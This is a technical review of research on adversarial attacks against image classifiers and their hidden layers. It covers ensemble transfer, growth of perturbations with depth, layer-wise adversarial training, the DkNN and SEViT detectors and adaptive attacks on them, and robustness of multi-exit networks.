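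Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, study an attacker who uses several models to fool one that they cannot see. They treat trained models as random draws from a distribution and write L_P(x′) for the average loss of an image x′ over that whole distribution. The attacker can only maximise the average over the N models they have. The transferability error is how far the result falls short of the best possible image x* within the budget:

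TE = L_P(x*) − L_P(x′)

For a squared-error loss, the average loss splits into two parts:

L_P(x′) = (f̄(x′) − y)² + Var f(x′)

The first part, which Yao and colleagues call vulnerability, is the error of the models' average prediction f̄. The second, diversity, is the variance of the models' predictions. They also derived an upper bound on the transferability error that shrinks as the attacker adds models and as those models become less dependent on one another.

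Each attack on a separate ResNet-18 used up to 18 of the 54 small networks trained for the experiment. The success rate rose with the number of networks used. Diversity contributed little directly because its value was about a tenth of the vulnerability or less.

In this theory, diversity helps an attacker who targets several models at once. It is hard to fool a varied set of models by attacking only one of them, but a perturbation that fools several varied models is more likely to fool others too. The same may be true of layers, so an attack on a few well-spaced layers could also fool those in between. A white-box attacker on a self-ensemble doesn't need to rely on transfer between layers, because they can include every layer in the loss.

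The theory gives the direction of the effect but no useful numbers for layers, because the layers of one network are not random draws from a single distribution and the bound is very loose. With 18 models, one term in the bound alone exceeds the largest value the loss can take.

### Growth with depth

Another explanation is that the perturbation may grow slightly at each layer, so that it is too small to change an early prediction but large enough to change the output. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) derived mathematically that a perturbation at any layer grows exponentially with the number of layers after it. In the paper's experiment, which added noise to one layer of a CIFAR-10 network at a time, noise in the lower layers reduced accuracy more.

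Measurements on attacked images show less regular growth. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) reports that sensitivity to an attack increased through the network overall, rising at the ReLU steps, which set negative activations to zero, and falling at the convolutional layers.

*Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) compared an FGSM perturbation with random noise of the same size. Both mostly grew in the first two stages of the network, but the FGSM perturbation grew faster. In the third stage, the noise shrank, while the FGSM perturbation grew sharply near the end. There it also lined up closely with the direction that the final residual unit (a block of layers with a shortcut around it) amplifies most.

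If the network amplified every disturbance, that would explain only half of the ResNet152 grid. A perturbation large enough to fool the probe at layer 10 would be even larger at layer 43, so the later prediction should fail too. Both halves make sense if the network amplifies some directions and damps others. Suppose each of five layers triples a disturbance in direction U and halves it in direction V, the early probe relies on V, and the output relies on U. An attack on the output uses U, so a disturbance of size 1 grows to 243 by the fifth layer without changing the early probe's prediction. An attack on the early probe uses V, so a disturbance of the same size shrinks to 0.03 before it reaches the output.

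Yun and colleagues recorded where the growth was largest in 12 combinations of dataset and network. In all four CIFAR-10 networks, the largest growth most often came at the final step, from the last features to the logits. This agrees with the sudden failure at the end of ResNet152 on the same dataset. On CIFAR-100 and in the ImageNet ResNets, it most often came at the step into the last block of convolutional layers. In both ImageNet networks that use VGG, an older convolutional design, it came at the first step, from the pixels to the first block.

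Their measure has a weakness here because it uses the absolute size of the change. If a layer's activations are simply on a larger scale than the previous layer's, the disturbance appears to grow even when it stays the same relative to the signal. Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, avoid this with a perturbation-to-signal ratio:

PSR_l = ‖h_l(x) − h_l(x + δ)‖ / ‖h_l(x)‖

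Measured after each convolutional layer, the ratio grew greatly with depth in naturally trained networks, which were trained only on clean images. Adversarial training limited this growth. The gap between the two kinds of network widened quickly in the early layers and more slowly after that.

### A weakness that starts early and appears late

When growth depends on direction, early layers could also be responsible for a failure that their own probes don't detect. In the example with U and V, the early probe classifies correctly throughout, but retraining the first layer to suppress U would protect the output. Two groups of researchers looked for the source of the weakness by changing how they trained different parts of a network.

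In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel divided VGG and ResNet networks into six modules. They trained each network on clean or adversarial images, then reset the modules before or after a chosen point and retrained them on the other kind of image, keeping the rest frozen. Retraining only the late modules on adversarial images did not make a network robust. In robust CIFAR-10 networks, retraining just the first two modules on clean images removed the robustness and barely changed clean accuracy.

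They then moved the cut through ResNet-18 one layer at a time. The benefit of adversarial retraining levelled off after the first seven layers. On ImageNet, the middle modules also mattered. They attributed this partly to the small share of the network's weights in its first modules.

Bakiskan and colleagues used a similar design, which they called partial adversarial training, on CIFAR-10. They also repeated each retraining with the kind of image the network was first trained on, to separate the effect of adversarial training from that of resetting layers. Their ResNet reached 48.4% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255 when they trained all of it adversarially, and 0% when they trained it all naturally. The table shows its accuracy under attack when they trained one part each way. In each column, they took the part named first from a fully trained network and froze it, then trained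 the other part from scratch.

| Convolutional layers before the cut (of 17) | Early natural, then late adversarial | Late adversarial, then early natural | Early adversarial, then late natural | Late natural, then early adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 13.4% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 43.1% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 13.6% |
| 9 | 17.5% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 29.8% |
| 13 | did not learn | 0.1% | 29.3% | 45.8% |

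The first two result columns both describe networks with natural early layers and adversarially trained late ones, but the order of training greatly affects accuracy under attack. When Bakiskan and colleagues retrained only the first layer of a robust network naturally, this accuracy fell from 48.4% to 13.4%. When they instead trained the later layers adversarially on top of a natural first layer, it was 47.6%. Later layers can apparently compensate for vulnerable early layers if they train on their output, but not if they have learned to depend on robust early layers that are then replaced.

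This compensation has a limit. With nine natural layers before the cut, accuracy dropped to 17.5%, and with slightly more, the later layers could not learn at all. Bakiskan and colleagues suggest that the disturbance had by then grown too large for the later layers to learn anything from their input. Their VGG network reached this limit with only four natural layers before the cut.

The 43.1% in the table is hard to reconcile with Siddiqui and Breuel's conclusion that adversarial training of the early layers is necessary. One possible reason is that Bakiskan and colleagues kept updating the running averages that the frozen layers use to rescale their activations. They did this because freezing the averages would have hampered training.

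Their claim that early layers matter most also depends on whether robustness is measured by loss or accuracy. Adversarial training of the first five layers, followed by natural training of the rest, cut the loss under attack from 38 to 20 but raised accuracy only to 1.4%. They preferred the loss because accuracy stays near zero until the improvement is large. But a cross-entropy of 38 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷ for the correct class, and 20 to about 10⁻⁹, so the network is confidently wrong in both cases. They also ran each experiment only once.

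Together, the two papers give good evidence that early layers let the harmful disturbance through and that changing those layers can stop it, but weaker evidence that early layers are the only place to stop it.

### Edges and textures

In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's example, an attack makes the network label a car a tortoise. The attack may miss the earlier layers because they represent different features from the later ones. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and a faint perturbation leaves the car's outline in place. If the attack creates evidence of a tortoise only in the layers that represent whole objects, the earlier layers should still indicate a car.

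This explanation fits the attack on the output, including the late rise in the target class's probability, but not the attacks on the early layers. Those attacks fooled the early probes on every image within the same budget, so the edge and texture features the probes used were easy to change. If later layers relied on those features, they should have failed too, but most of their predictions stayed correct.

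Siddiqui and Breuel's plots of activations are also evidence against the idea that early features stay intact. They projected activations from a ResNet-50 onto two dimensions, using 100 positions from each of 1,000 images, and compared clean images with adversarial ones. The two distributions differed from the first block on and hardly overlapped after the fourth. The attack had produced combinations of features that do not occur in clean images. If it had replaced a car's features with those of a tortoise, the attacked activations would have fallen within the range of clean ones.

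The early features may therefore change in many ways but still keep enough evidence of a car for a linear probe to detect. In adversarially trained networks, the two distributions were much closer together, and Siddiqui and Breuel concluded that successful attacks on those networks probably do turn one class's features into another's. So the account of the car and the tortoise may fit robust networks better than the undefended ones it was meant to explain.

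### Weak probes and barely successful attacks

Some of the decorrelation could come from the experiment itself. An attack that only just changes the output's prediction is far from its full strength, and a slightly stronger one might fool other layers as well. Accuracy can't be used to check this because it ignores confidence. As Bakiskan and colleagues point out, a network that gives the wrong class 51% probability and one that gives it 99% both score zero. Plotting each layer's margin against the attack budget would show whether the other layers are close to failing or barely affected.

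The strength of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's attack is uncertain. But Inkawhich and colleagues found a similar pattern with a larger budget, so a weak attack is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The linear probes may also contribute to the poor transfer of attacks between layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained each probe for a single epoch on all the activations of its layer. With images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, as in their main experiments, the first blocks of ResNet152 have about 800,000 activations, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Many different sets of weights would classify those images equally well, and after one epoch the result may still depend on the probe's random starting weights. An attack on the probe would exploit this random part of its weights, which no other layer shares. The attack would then fool that probe completely but transfer badly, even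 if the network's own features were equally vulnerable at every layer.

Suppose two probes were trained on the same layer from different random starts. If an attack on one left the other's predictions correct, part of the decorrelation between layers would come from the probes rather than the network.

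## Two earlier defences that consult hidden layers

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed a defence that checks a network's prediction against its hidden layers, six years before Fort and Lakshminarayanan described layer decorrelation. They reasoned that an attacked image still resembles its true class when it enters the network, so if the network mislabels it, some layer must have moved it towards the wrong class. Their method, DkNN, looks for that move without training probes, by comparing the image's activations at each layer with those of the training images.

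### Counting neighbours at every layer

The defender first runs the training images through a finished network and stores their activations. For a new image x, DkNN finds the k training images with the most similar activations at each layer and collects their labels. If Ω_λ is the list of labels at layer λ, the nonconformity of x with a candidate class j is the number of neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label:

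α(x, j) = Σ_λ |{ i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j }|

This count needs a standard of comparison, because some clean images have mixed neighbours too. Papernot and McDaniel therefore held out a calibration set of several hundred labelled images and computed the count for each one with its true label. If A is the list of these counts, the score of class j is the share of them that are at least as high as the new image's:

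p_j(x) = |{ a ∈ A : a ≥ α(x, j) }| / |A|

DkNN predicts the class with the highest score, and that score is the prediction's credibility. A credibility of 0.03 means that only 3% of the calibration images had this little support for their own labels. DkNN also reports a confidence, which is 1 minus the second-highest score.

Suppose a network has three layers, k is 5, and someone has altered a handwritten six. The 15 neighbours have these labels:

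| Layer | Sixes | Fives | Eights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 1 |

The nonconformity is 15 − 8 = 7 for five, 9 for six and 14 for eight. Suppose that in a calibration set of 20 images, 14 have a nonconformity of 0, three have 1, and the others have 3, 7 and 10. Two of these values are at least 7, so five scores 0.10. Only one is at least 9, so six scores 0.05, and every other class scores 0. DkNN wrongly predicts five, but with a credibility of only 0.10. Its confidence is 0.95, which gives no warning, because confidence only measures how low the other classes' scores are. An unaltered six with 15 matching neighbours would have a credibility of 1. If one of those neighbours were from another class, the credibility would drop to 0.30.

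### What Papernot and McDaniel reported

They tested DkNN with k = 75 on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). On clean images, its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the underlying network's. They then made adversarial examples against that network's output with three attacks: FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image. The table shows the accuracy of the network alone and then of DkNN. The budgets apply to FGSM and BIM and assume pixel values from 0 to 1.

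| Dataset and budget | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.25 | 27.1% → 54.9% | 0.7% → 16.8% | 0.7% → 94.4% |
| SVHN, 0.05 | 9.3% → 28.6% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 4.7% → 80.5% |
| GTSRB, 0.1 | 12.3% → 22.3% | 6.5% → 13.6% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

The gains in the last column are large but the least impressive, because the Carlini-Wagner attack, with the settings used here, stops as soon as the network's label changes. Its images are therefore only barely misclassified, and few of their neighbours belong to the wrong class. BIM uses more of its perturbation budget, and DkNN classified fewer than one in five of its images correctly.

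Papernot and McDaniel relied more on the credibility score. It was below 0.5 for most attacked images of traffic signs, while the network itself often gave a wrong class more than 90% probability after FGSM or BIM. A system could therefore refuse to classify images with low credibility.

Papernot and McDaniel also tried an attack designed for DkNN. It picked an image of another class with similar first-layer activations and altered the original until its activations in that layer were close to the chosen image's. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with a perturbation limit of 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN images with a limit of 0.1. They pointed out that many of the successful images had become ambiguous to people too, as if the attack had partly drawn the new digit.

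### An attack on all the neighbours

That attack was harder than necessary. DkNN adds up the neighbours from all layers, so an attacker can leave the first layer's neighbours unchanged and still succeed if another class has the highest total. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, therefore attacked the layers together.

They first had to find a usable gradient. The number of neighbours changes in jumps, so a tiny change to the image usually leaves it the same and the gradient is zero. They replaced each jump with a smooth step function σ. The attack selects m training images xᵢ from a wrong class and looks for the perturbation that minimises

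Σᵢ Σ_λ σ( ‖f_λ(xᵢ) − f_λ(x + δ)‖ − η_λ )

Here f_λ gives the activations at layer λ, and η_λ is a typical distance from an image to its k-th nearest neighbour. Each term is close to 0 when xᵢ is near enough to count as a neighbour and close to 1 when it isn't. Minimising the sum makes as many wrong-class images as possible count as neighbours, at whichever layers this is easiest.

On MNIST, DkNN classified 98.8% of clean images correctly. At a budget of 0.2, the first-layer attack left its accuracy at 88.9%, and the new attack reduced it to 17.4%. At 0.3, the accuracy was zero. Sitawarin and Wagner show one example in detail, a six that DkNN labels a five after the attack. As decorrelation would predict, most first-layer neighbours of the attacked images are still sixes, but almost all last-layer neighbours are fives, and the later layers' votes outnumber the first layer's.

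Credibility was more reliable than accuracy under attack. Successful adversarial images had an average credibility of about 0.10 at a budget of 0.2, compared with 0.66 for clean images. But rejecting everything below 0.1 lowered accuracy on clean images to 91.2%, which is poor for MNIST. It also let through 28% of the adversarial examples at a budget of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3, even though the attack was not designed to raise credibility.

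The attack in Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, also updates its selected training images as it runs and starts from several points. It succeeded on all 100 test images for every defence in the comparison. The perturbation's average Euclidean norm was 1.75 for DkNN and 1.40 for the plain network, so using neighbours made the attack somewhat harder. The average was 2.83 for an adversarially trained network without neighbour search, although that figure and the plain network's come from a different attack.

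They then aimed for high credibility. When they required about 98% of the neighbours to come from the wrong class, the average perturbation grew to 3.39, yet the credibility was still only about 0.275, for the same reason that one neighbour from another class lowered it so much in the example above. Reaching a credibility of 1 took an average perturbation of 4.03. Changes of this size are clearly visible and contain features of the target digit. This is the best evidence in DkNN's favour, though it covers only MNIST, and Sitawarin and Wagner warned that a better attack might overturn it.

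Later work extended the tests to colour photographs. *ASK* (2021) reports that a new attack reduced DkNN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 35% when DkNN used the third convolutional layer, compared with 59% and 61% under two older attacks. Adding the fourth layer raised accuracy under the new attack to 41%. This gain of about six points is far less than independent layers would have to contribute for this kind of defence to work well.

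It isn't clear that DkNN needs many layers. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) cites a finding that DkNN detects attacks best when it uses only the penultimate layer. However, in Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 tests, a version with only that layer could be fooled with smaller perturbations (1.52) than the full version. The first result is a detection rate, while the second is the perturbation size a direct attack needs.

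### A vote among the early blocks of a transformer

Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar (2022), in *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification*, started from an observation much like the one later made on ResNet152. When they attacked a vision transformer, its activations moved little from their clean values in the early blocks and further towards the last ones. They concluded that the early features were "harder to attack", but the measurement only shows that an attack on the output changes those features little.

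SEViT adds a four-layer classifier to each early block of ViT-B/16. These classifiers take the patch tokens as input, which are vectors that represent individual image patches. The class token, a summary vector from which the transformer makes its final prediction, carried too little information in the early blocks. In the main tests, SEViT took a majority vote of the classifiers on the first five blocks and the transformer's own output.

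The first dataset had 7,000 chest X-rays, either normal or showing tuberculosis. The second had 3,662 photographs of the retina, which Almalik and colleagues sorted into healthy eyes and eyes with diabetic retinopathy. They used five attacks: FGSM, PGD, BIM, AutoPGD (the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack) and Carlini-Wagner. The largest perturbation budget was 0.03, or about 8/255. The attacker had full access to the transformer but did not know that the added classifiers existed.

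| Images and model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | BIM | AutoPGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, transformer | 96.4% | 55.7% | 32.3% | 29.0% | 21.3% | 47.8% |
| X-rays, SEViT | 94.6% | 89.3% | 88.4% | 86.7% | 86.5% | 93.6% |
| Retinas, transformer | 97.6% | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| Retinas, SEViT | 85.6% | 81.0% | 77.6% | 77.1% | 79.0% | 78.3% |

These attacks were transferred from the transformer, so they did not target the other five of SEViT's six voters. SEViT's accuracy on the retinal images also hardly depended on the attack budget. Under PGD, it was 78.1% at a budget of 0.003 and 77.6% at 0.03. The attack seems to have made the transformer's vote wrong and done little else. Even the smallest budget was enough to cut the transformer's own accuracy to 1.4%.

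Another problem with the X-ray results is that the attacks, which ran with mostly default settings, were probably too weak. White-box PGD at this budget usually reduces an undefended network's accuracy to 0%, as it did on the retinal images, but here the accuracy was still 32% under PGD and 21% under AutoPGD.

The vote also lowered accuracy on clean retinal images by 12 percentage points. Almalik and colleagues tried choosing the early classifiers at random for each vote, which they expected to help against an attacker who knew about them. Under PGD at 0.03, accuracy was 42% when one early classifier voted with the transformer, which is worse than guessing, and 79% when two did. Accuracy was lower with one early classifier because, if the attack fooled one of the two voting models, the other could at best force a tie. They did not test the random choice against an attacker who knew about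 the early classifiers.

SEViT can also flag an image when its classifiers disagree. For every pair of classifiers, it computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. It combines these numbers into one score:

D(x) = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(qᵢ, qⱼ)² )

Here qᵢ is the distribution over classes from classifier i, and the transformer's output counts as one of these distributions. SEViT treats the image as an attack if D(x) exceeds a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a random attacked image has a higher D(x) than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Among images that had fooled the transformer, the average AUC was 0.93 for every attack except FGSM. For FGSM on the retinal images, it was 0.76.

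Almalik and colleagues left a full white-box test to future work. Almalik (2022), a master's thesis on the same model, also tested it only against an attacker who did not know about the defence. Imam, Almakky and colleagues (2023), in *SEDA*, retested SEViT on the X-rays with three early classifiers and found 81.3% accuracy under AutoPGD. They were mainly concerned with its size, because the three classifiers added 1.9 billion parameters to a transformer of 86 million. Small convolutional classifiers with 3 million parameters in total did slightly better, at 84.9%. Imam, Huzaifa and Azz (2023), in *On enhancing the robustness of Vision Transformers*, used SEViT as a baseline. They hoped to improve on it partly by switching to a separate convolutional network, hypothesising that images made to fool one network would not fool the other. No white-box test of SEViT itself seems to have appeared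 by late 2026.

### Why flagging is the weaker aim

Both defences can reject an image instead of classifying it. A classifier has to recover the true class of an attacked image, while a detector only has to detect that something is wrong. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) worked out how much easier detection is.

He counts a detector as robust on an image x, up to distance ε, if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within ε. The first condition excludes a detector that rejects everything. Every robust classifier meets this definition, but a robust detector may be unable to name the class of an attacked image.

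Tramèr proved that such a detector can nevertheless be turned into a classifier robust up to ε/2. Suppose the classifier receives an image x′ within ε/2 of x.

1. If the detector accepts x′, the classifier returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the clean image x is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 from x′ and so at most ε from x. Since the detector is robust up to ε, its label for that image must be correct.

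For a neural network, the search would take impossibly long, so this classifier is impractical. But Tramèr argued that a lack of training data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does. A detector that works at 8/255 should then be about as surprising as an equally accurate classifier at 4/255. He checked 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One was the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's activations lie from the average for each class. Its reported results on CIFAR-10 implied 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, where the best classifier reached 59%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only attacks that were not adapted to the detector.

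Tramèr's definition also gives a fairer measure of DkNN's credibility threshold. At a budget of 0.2, the 2019 attack fooled DkNN on about 83% of MNIST images. If 28% of those adversarial examples passed the threshold, the attacker succeeded on about 23% of all images, and DkNN's robust accuracy with rejection was at most 77%. At a budget of 0.3, the same calculation gives at most 57%. An adversarially trained classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 94% robust accuracy under Square Attack at a budget of 0.25, without rejecting any inputs.

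### When the attacker optimises agreement

A detector based on disagreement works as long as the attacker ignores it. Its score is usually a differentiable function of the image, so an attacker who knows about the detector can use gradient descent to lower the score while raising the probability of a wrong class.

Carlini and Wagner demonstrated this a year before DkNN, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). One of their ten targets was a detector by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues, a second neural network that takes the classifier's intermediate layers as input. The detector caught 99% of simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as one more class that the image had to avoid, and attacked the classifier and the detector as a single network. This defeated the detector completely, with changes that people still could not see. Keeping the detector's weights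 secret helped little, because images made to fool one detector could also fool another 98% of the time if the perturbations were about 28% larger.

The same approach would apply to SEViT, because its added classifiers all have gradients. Suppose each of its six voting classifiers gives one class a probability of 90% and the other 10%. On a clean image, they all agree and the detector's score, D(x), is 0. An attack that flips only the transformer's output raises the score to about 5.6. Flipping four of the six changes the majority vote but raises the score to about 7.0. Flipping all six to the same wrong class returns the score to 0, so the attack defeats both the vote and the detector. The detector does force the attacker to fool all six classifiers instead of four, and it would offer real protection if no perturbation within the budget could fool all six. Nobody seems to have measured whether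 one can for SEViT.

An attack designed with knowledge of the detector can still be a weak test. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) describes an attack by someone with partial knowledge of its detector. Like the attacks on DkNN, it targets neighbour counts across layers. The detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied at least 56% robust accuracy with rejection at a Euclidean distance of 4. Tramèr compared this with the 10% robust accuracy of the best classifier at a distance of 2, and concluded that a stronger attack could probably break the detector.

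Researchers still build detectors on hidden layers. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, includes attacks designed to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time.

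## Networks with several exits, trained together

A multi-exit network has small classifiers at several depths, so it can stop early on easy images and save computation. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the network stops at the first exit whose highest class probability exceeds a preset threshold. These exits resemble the probes on ResNet152, but in most multi-exit networks the exits and layers are trained together, and attacks on one exit often seem to fool the others.

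### What joint training changes

A probe on a frozen network can only use features that the network learned for its final output. In joint training, the loss is a weighted sum over all N exits:

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · L(fᵢ(x), y)

Here fᵢ is the prediction at exit i and wᵢ is its weight. Each layer receives gradients from every exit after it, so the early layers have to learn features that suit several classifiers. The exits can also pull the shared parameters in different directions, a problem that *Adaptive AI* (2026) calls gradient conflict.

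Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, trained six exits on finished networks whose own weights were frozen, then trained new networks jointly with their exits. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the best exit on VGG-16 reached 59.3% accuracy with the network frozen and 63.1% with joint training. On a Wide ResNet, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 62.2%. Joint training therefore made the shared features more useful to the exits, though the comparison used only clean images.

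### Attacks on one exit or on all of them

*Triple Wins* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defined three attacks on networks with several exits. A single attack raises the loss at one exit. An average attack raises the mean loss over all exits. A max-average attack runs a single attack on each exit and keeps the perturbation with the highest mean loss over all exits. Suppose single attacks on exits 1, 2 and 3 produce losses of (6, 1, 0.5), (2, 5, 2) and (0.5, 2, 5) at the three exits. The means are 2.5, 3 and 2.5, so the max-average attack uses the perturbation made for exit 2.

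They added six early exits to ResNet-38 and trained it on CIFAR-10, either without adversarial training or with one of three kinds of it. The table shows the network's accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, taking its answer from the first exit that is confident enough.

| Target of the attack | No adversarial training | Trained on attacks on the final output | Trained on average attacks | Trained on max-average attacks |
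|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 92.4% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 83.8% |
| Exit 1 | 0.1% | 12.0% | 71.6% | 69.7% |
| Exit 2 | 0.0% | 5.6% | 66.7% | 63.1% |
| Exit 3 | 0.0% | 42.7% | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Final output | 0.1% | 42.7% | 47.5% | 49.8% |
| All exits, average | 0.0% | 9.1% | 42.1% | 43.3% |
| All exits, max-average | 0.0% | 7.2% | 40.5% | 43.4% |

The near-zero figures for the undefended network do not prove that attacks transfer between exits. An attack on exit 1 can succeed without transfer, because a confident wrong answer there ends the computation. An attack on the final output can succeed if it merely makes the early exits less confident, so that the image continues to the end.

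In the network trained on attacks on the final output, all the exits saw the attacked images during training, but a direct attack on exit 2 still reduced accuracy to 5.6%. Hu and colleagues attributed this weakness to "limited transferability" between exits, meaning that perturbations that fool the final output may not fool exit 2, and so may not train it to resist direct attacks. In MobileNetV2, which had only two early exits, the same kind of training kept accuracy at 35.2% or higher under every attack they tried.

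Training on max-average attacks gave ResNet-38 the best protection. Its lowest accuracy under any of the nine attacks was 43.3%, compared with 42.3% for an adversarially trained ResNet-38 without early exits, and the network with early exits needed 27% less computation. The lowest accuracy, which Hu and colleagues call the worst case, is measured by applying the same attack to the whole test set. An attacker who chose the best of the nine attacks for each image could lower it further.

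### Training exits to depend less on one another

By contrast, Ham, Park and colleagues (2023) argued in *NEO-KD* that exits share so many weights that an attack on one also damages the rest, and that Hu and colleagues' training did not directly address this. Their method adds two forms of distillation, in which a network learns to match another set of predictions as well as the correct labels.

In the first, each exit's prediction on an attacked image is trained to match the average of that exit's and its immediate neighbours' predictions on the clean image. This gives each exit a good target without training all the exits towards the same one.

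The second gives each exit a different set of wrong classes. Suppose all three exits of a four-class network give a clean image probabilities of 0.60 for dog, 0.20 for cat, 0.12 for horse and 0.08 for car. Exit 1 keeps only dog and cat, which become 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling. Exit 2 keeps dog and horse (0.83 and 0.17), and exit 3 keeps dog and car (0.88 and 0.12). Each exit learns to give its own rescaled probabilities for the attacked image. The sets change at random every epoch. Ham and colleagues hoped that exits trained this way would make different mistakes.

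The NEO-KD experiments used a small convolutional network for MNIST and MSDNet, an architecture designed for early exits, for the other datasets. The table gives each exit's accuracy under the average attack, first with adversarial training alone and then with NEO-KD. The attack used 100 steps of PGD on CIFAR-100 and 50 on the other datasets.

| Dataset and budget | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit 4 | Exit 5 | Exit 6 | Exit 7 |
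|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 85.2 → 86.2% | 95.9 → 96.9% | 97.2 → 97.4% | – | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 38.0 → 41.7% | 41.4 → 45.4% | 40.7 → 45.5% | – | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 16.8 → 20.4% | 17.2 → 21.3% | 19.0 → 23.2% | 19.4 → 24.4% | 19.0 → 24.4% | 17.9 → 23.8% | 17.0 → 22.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 2/255 | 25.2 → 28.2% | 27.3 → 31.1% | 28.9 → 30.6% | 28.1 → 31.6% | 28.5 → 31.2% | – | – |
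| ImageNet, 2/255 | 18.2 → 22.4% | 24.2 → 28.6% | 28.2 → 31.8% | 28.7 → 32.8% | 28.5 → 34.3% | – | – |

NEO-KD improved robustness at every exit, usually by three to five points on the colour datasets. The later exits were sometimes less robust than the middle ones. Ham and colleagues explain that attacks on later exits tend to raise the total loss more, so average and max-average attacks concentrate on them.

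NEO-KD's AutoAttack results are a less reliable guide than its PGD results. Its mean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 39.4% under AutoAttack, far above the 22.8% under PGD, and its gain over adversarial training alone shrank to 1.4 points. The version of AutoAttack used counted an attack as successful only if all seven exits misclassified the image. If it returned the original image after a failed attack, as AutoAttack normally does, an image that fooled only six exits would count as correct at all seven.

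### How far an attack on one exit reaches

Ham and colleagues also measured transfer between exits directly on CIFAR-100. They selected images that every exit classified correctly, attacked each exit in turn with 50-step PGD and recorded how many images each of the seven exits then misclassified. The resulting grid is like the one for ResNet152, but it includes only images that were classified correctly before the attack, so mistakes that weak early exits make without an attack are not counted. The table shows three rows of the grid for the network with adversarial training alone.

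| Attacked exit | Exit 1 wrong | Exit 2 wrong | Exit 3 wrong | Exit 4 wrong | Exit 5 wrong | Exit 6 wrong | Exit 7 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.6% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 17.8% | 15.0% | 12.6% | 12.9% |
| 4 | 27.3% | 27.5% | 32.4% | 73.3% | 30.4% | 24.6% | 23.4% |
| 7 | 16.4% | 15.0% | 15.9% | 17.6% | 21.0% | 35.6% | 80.0% |

Attacks fooled the exit they targeted on 77% of images and the other exits on 24%. Transfer averaged 31% between neighbouring exits and 15% between the first and the last. Ham and colleagues call this transfer high, but the pattern looks much like the layer decorrelation in ResNet152, where attacks also affected distant layers least. The two lines of research therefore seem to conflict partly because they describe similar results differently.

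The grids for other training methods show how much training can change transfer. The last column of the table is the average success at the other exits divided by the average success at the attacked exit.

| Training on CIFAR-100 | Attacked exit wrong | Other exits wrong | Relative transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 77.2% | 23.7% | 31% |
| With every exit copying the last one | 74.6% | 33.4% | 45% |
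| With neighbour distillation only | 65.1% | 22.8% | 35% |
| NEO-KD | 60.8% | 20.1% | 33% |

Transfer rose sharply when every exit copied the last one, even though the architecture and exit positions were the same. This is good evidence that what the exits learn affects how many weaknesses they share.

The evidence that NEO-KD makes exits less dependent on one another is weaker. NEO-KD reduced transfer from 23.7% to 20.1%, but it reduced the success of direct attacks even more, so relative transfer rose slightly. Most of the benefit seems to come from exits that are harder to fool in general. A test on CIFAR-10 also suggests this. Assigning different wrong classes to the exits, without neighbour distillation, lowered mean accuracy under attack from 40.0% to 39.0%. Neighbour distillation alone raised it to 41.0%, and the two together raised it to 44.2%.

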